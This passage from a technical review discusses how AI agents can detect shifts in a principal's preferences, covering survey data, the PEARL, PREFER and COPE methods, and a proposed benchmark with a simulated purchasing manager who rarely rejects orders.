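Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to make the simulated changes realistic. In each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again.

The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. That happened in 17.5% of 470 events (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The share rises to 45.7% with a threshold of two points and falls to 6.6% with a threshold of four.

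These figures aren't adjusted for the ordinary variation in how people answer the same question twice, so some of the apparent changes may be noise. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and the preferences concerned everyday matters such as food, exercise and planning, so the surveys give little idea of how often a manager's purchasing standards change. But they suggest that an agent should pay attention to events in the principal's life or work, and that most such events won't change much.

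### Adapting when predictions fail

A system can also look for a change in its own prediction errors, without the user having to explain anything. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) applied this idea to choosing between language-model responses, using ratings that 1,500 people gave to responses from 21 models. For each request, the system picks one of four responses and receives only that response's rating, scaled from 0 to 1.

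PEARL predicts the rating $\mu$ of each response and compares the prediction for the chosen one with the actual rating $r$. For each user, it keeps a running average of the errors,

$$e_{\text{new}} = 0.3\,e_{\text{old}} + 0.7\,|r-\mu|,$$

and picks the response with the highest value of

$$\mu + 4\,e\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ measures how uncertain the model is about that response. When its predictions are accurate, $e$ is small and PEARL nearly always picks the response it expects the user to like best. After a run of bad predictions, it tries more of the responses it is unsure about. If an error is larger than the user's running average, PEARL also becomes less certain about similar cases, while keeping its confidence elsewhere. A user who starts to want longer answers may still care just as much about accuracy.

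The researchers trained the model on half of each user's data and then reversed the ratings of some users, so that their favourite responses became their least favourite. They compared PEARL with a *greedy* policy, which learns from new ratings too but always picks the response with the highest predicted rating. These are the average ratings after ten passes through the data:

| Users whose ratings reversed | PEARL | Greedy | Model that stops learning | Random choice |
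|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

When no preferences changed, exploration lowered performance only slightly, and the difference could be chance. When half of the users reversed their preferences, PEARL gained 0.040 over the greedy policy, but the advantage appeared only in later passes through the data. After the first pass, the two were practically level when half of the users reversed, and the greedy policy was ahead by 0.013 when a quarter did. The later passes repeat the same requests, which a real user would be unlikely to do.

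To test gradual change, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy reversed the ratings of 75% of users step by step over three passes. The greedy policy scored higher than PEARL after the first pass (0.664 to 0.648) and the third (0.603 to 0.595), but PEARL later overtook it, finishing at 0.641 to 0.605. A version of PEARL that explored in the same way but never reopened old conclusions reached 0.639, so nearly all of the gain came from exploration. When the ratings of half the users reversed suddenly, reopening old conclusions accounted for 0.025 of the 0.040 gain.

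### PEARL's rule with rare rejections

PEARL gets a rating after every choice and leaves yes-or-no feedback to future work. A rough calculation shows why its current settings wouldn't suit the purchasing agent. Suppose the agent predicts a 99% chance of approval for every order. Each approval then gives an error of 0.01, and each rejection an error of 0.99. One rejection raises the running average of the error from 0.01 to about 0.70, but three approvals bring it back below 0.03. By the time the next rejection arrives, perhaps 50 or 100 orders later, the first has almost no effect on the average.

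PEARL reopens old conclusions only if the running average is already above 0.05, so a single rejection after a long run of approvals wouldn't be enough. A second would have to follow within three orders. If the manager's preferences haven't changed and they reject 1% of orders, this happens about once in 3,500 orders. If the rejection rate doubles, it takes about 900 orders. The CUSUM that counts rejections detected the same doubling sooner, after about 670 orders, and its false alarms were less frequent, at 10,000 orders apart. If the manager loosens and rejects only 0.5% of orders, PEARL's rule would take about 13,600 orders to respond, so loosening would make PEARL less likely to reopen old conclusions.

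Different settings would help, but they must keep evidence over hundreds of orders, as CUSUM does. PEARL's fast response is better suited to detailed ratings, where one surprising score provides a lot of information.

### How much feedback the tests supplied

In *PREFER*, Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026) also tested a gradual change, using a system that summarises product reviews and learns which aspects of a product each shopper cares about. The system received a score every time. In a simulation, a shopper's main interest shifted slowly from one aspect to another without an announcement, and the system's estimate lagged behind. A version that always used the review sentences it rated highest recovered less well than one that chose partly at random.

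*COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested the sparsest feedback, with simulated users who responded with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. When a user didn't respond, the model predicted the user's score and learned from that. Cutting feedback from 75% to 25% lowered performance only from 4.74 to 4.58 out of 10, while the untrained model scored 2.36. However, these results come from users with fixed preferences. After an unannounced change, the model would keep learning from predictions based on the old preferences until the user responded. Cao and colleagues report that the method also works when preferences shift, but even 25% feedback gives the model about 13 comments and scores in 51 interactions. The purchasing agent would need 1,300 orders to collect 13 rejections.

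| Test | Feedback | How often | Did the user announce the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Corrections, and answers to the agent's questions | After every mistake while learning | Not in advance, but corrections could reveal it |
| Li and colleagues | None, only past conversations | Never | No, but the user mentioned a life event |
| Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy | A rating of the chosen response | Every time | No |
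| Roy and colleagues | A score for each summary | Every time | No |

None of these tests has a rejection rate of a few per cent, and there seems to be no published test that does. Researchers have only recently begun to vary preferences during a task. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with a user, lists seven earlier benchmarks that all keep the user's preferences fixed within a task.

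The changes were also much larger than a small shift in a boundary. The household users' preferences reversed, and PEARL's users came to like what they had disliked. When a manager's rejection rate doubles from 1% to 2%, 99% of orders still get the same verdict. How quickly these systems recovered is therefore weak evidence of how quickly they would notice that a manager had become slightly stricter. The failure of the agent that stopped asking questions is more likely to carry over, because rare rejections would give it even less evidence that its notes were wrong.

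### A test with rare rejections

Researchers could fill this gap by testing AI systems with a simulated manager who rejects about 1% of orders and gives no reasons. They would first give a system the boldness scores and verdicts for a few thousand past orders, then new verdicts in weekly batches of 120. After each batch, the system would state whether the boundary between accepted and rejected orders had moved, in which direction, and how sure it was.

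Some managers would tighten their boundary from 2.326 to 2.054, some would loosen it to 2.576, and many would leave it unchanged. In other runs, the proposer would become more cautious or the manager would start to miss bad orders, to test whether the system mistakes either for a loosening. The system's delays would be compared with those of the CUSUM on boldness scores, which are about 250 and 550 orders for a blurred boundary. Measuring the system's false-alarm rate would take many runs with no change, because false alarms 10,000 orders apart would occur only about 30 times in 300,000 orders.

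The test should score tightening and loosening separately, because a system that detects 90% of tightenings and no loosenings has the same average score as one that detects 45% of each.

In a second version, the system would choose which orders to file and could ask the manager questions. Researchers would count the unwanted orders it files before adjusting to a tightening and the acceptable orders it withholds after a loosening. They would also count its questions, since a system that asks about everything would detect every change but save the manager no work. Some runs should contain no orders above the old boundary unless the system files one, so that it can learn of a loosening only by asking or by filing such an order.

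Repeating the test with a short reason attached to each rejection would show how much a system depends on wording. In HorizonBench, a single explicit sentence made a large difference even for recent models.

The test also needs human reviewers, who are less consistent than a simulated manager and often miss things at permission prompts. Researchers could give each reviewer a written purchasing policy and replace it with a stricter or looser one halfway through, so that the researchers know the date and direction of every change. Few people would review thousands of orders for a study, so the change would have to be larger to be detectable in fewer orders. If the rejection rate rose from 2% to 10%, a counting CUSUM would need roughly 45 orders to detect the rise, with false alarms about 2,000 orders apart. Some reviewers should keep the original policy throughout, to show how much fatigue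 alone changes the rejection rate.
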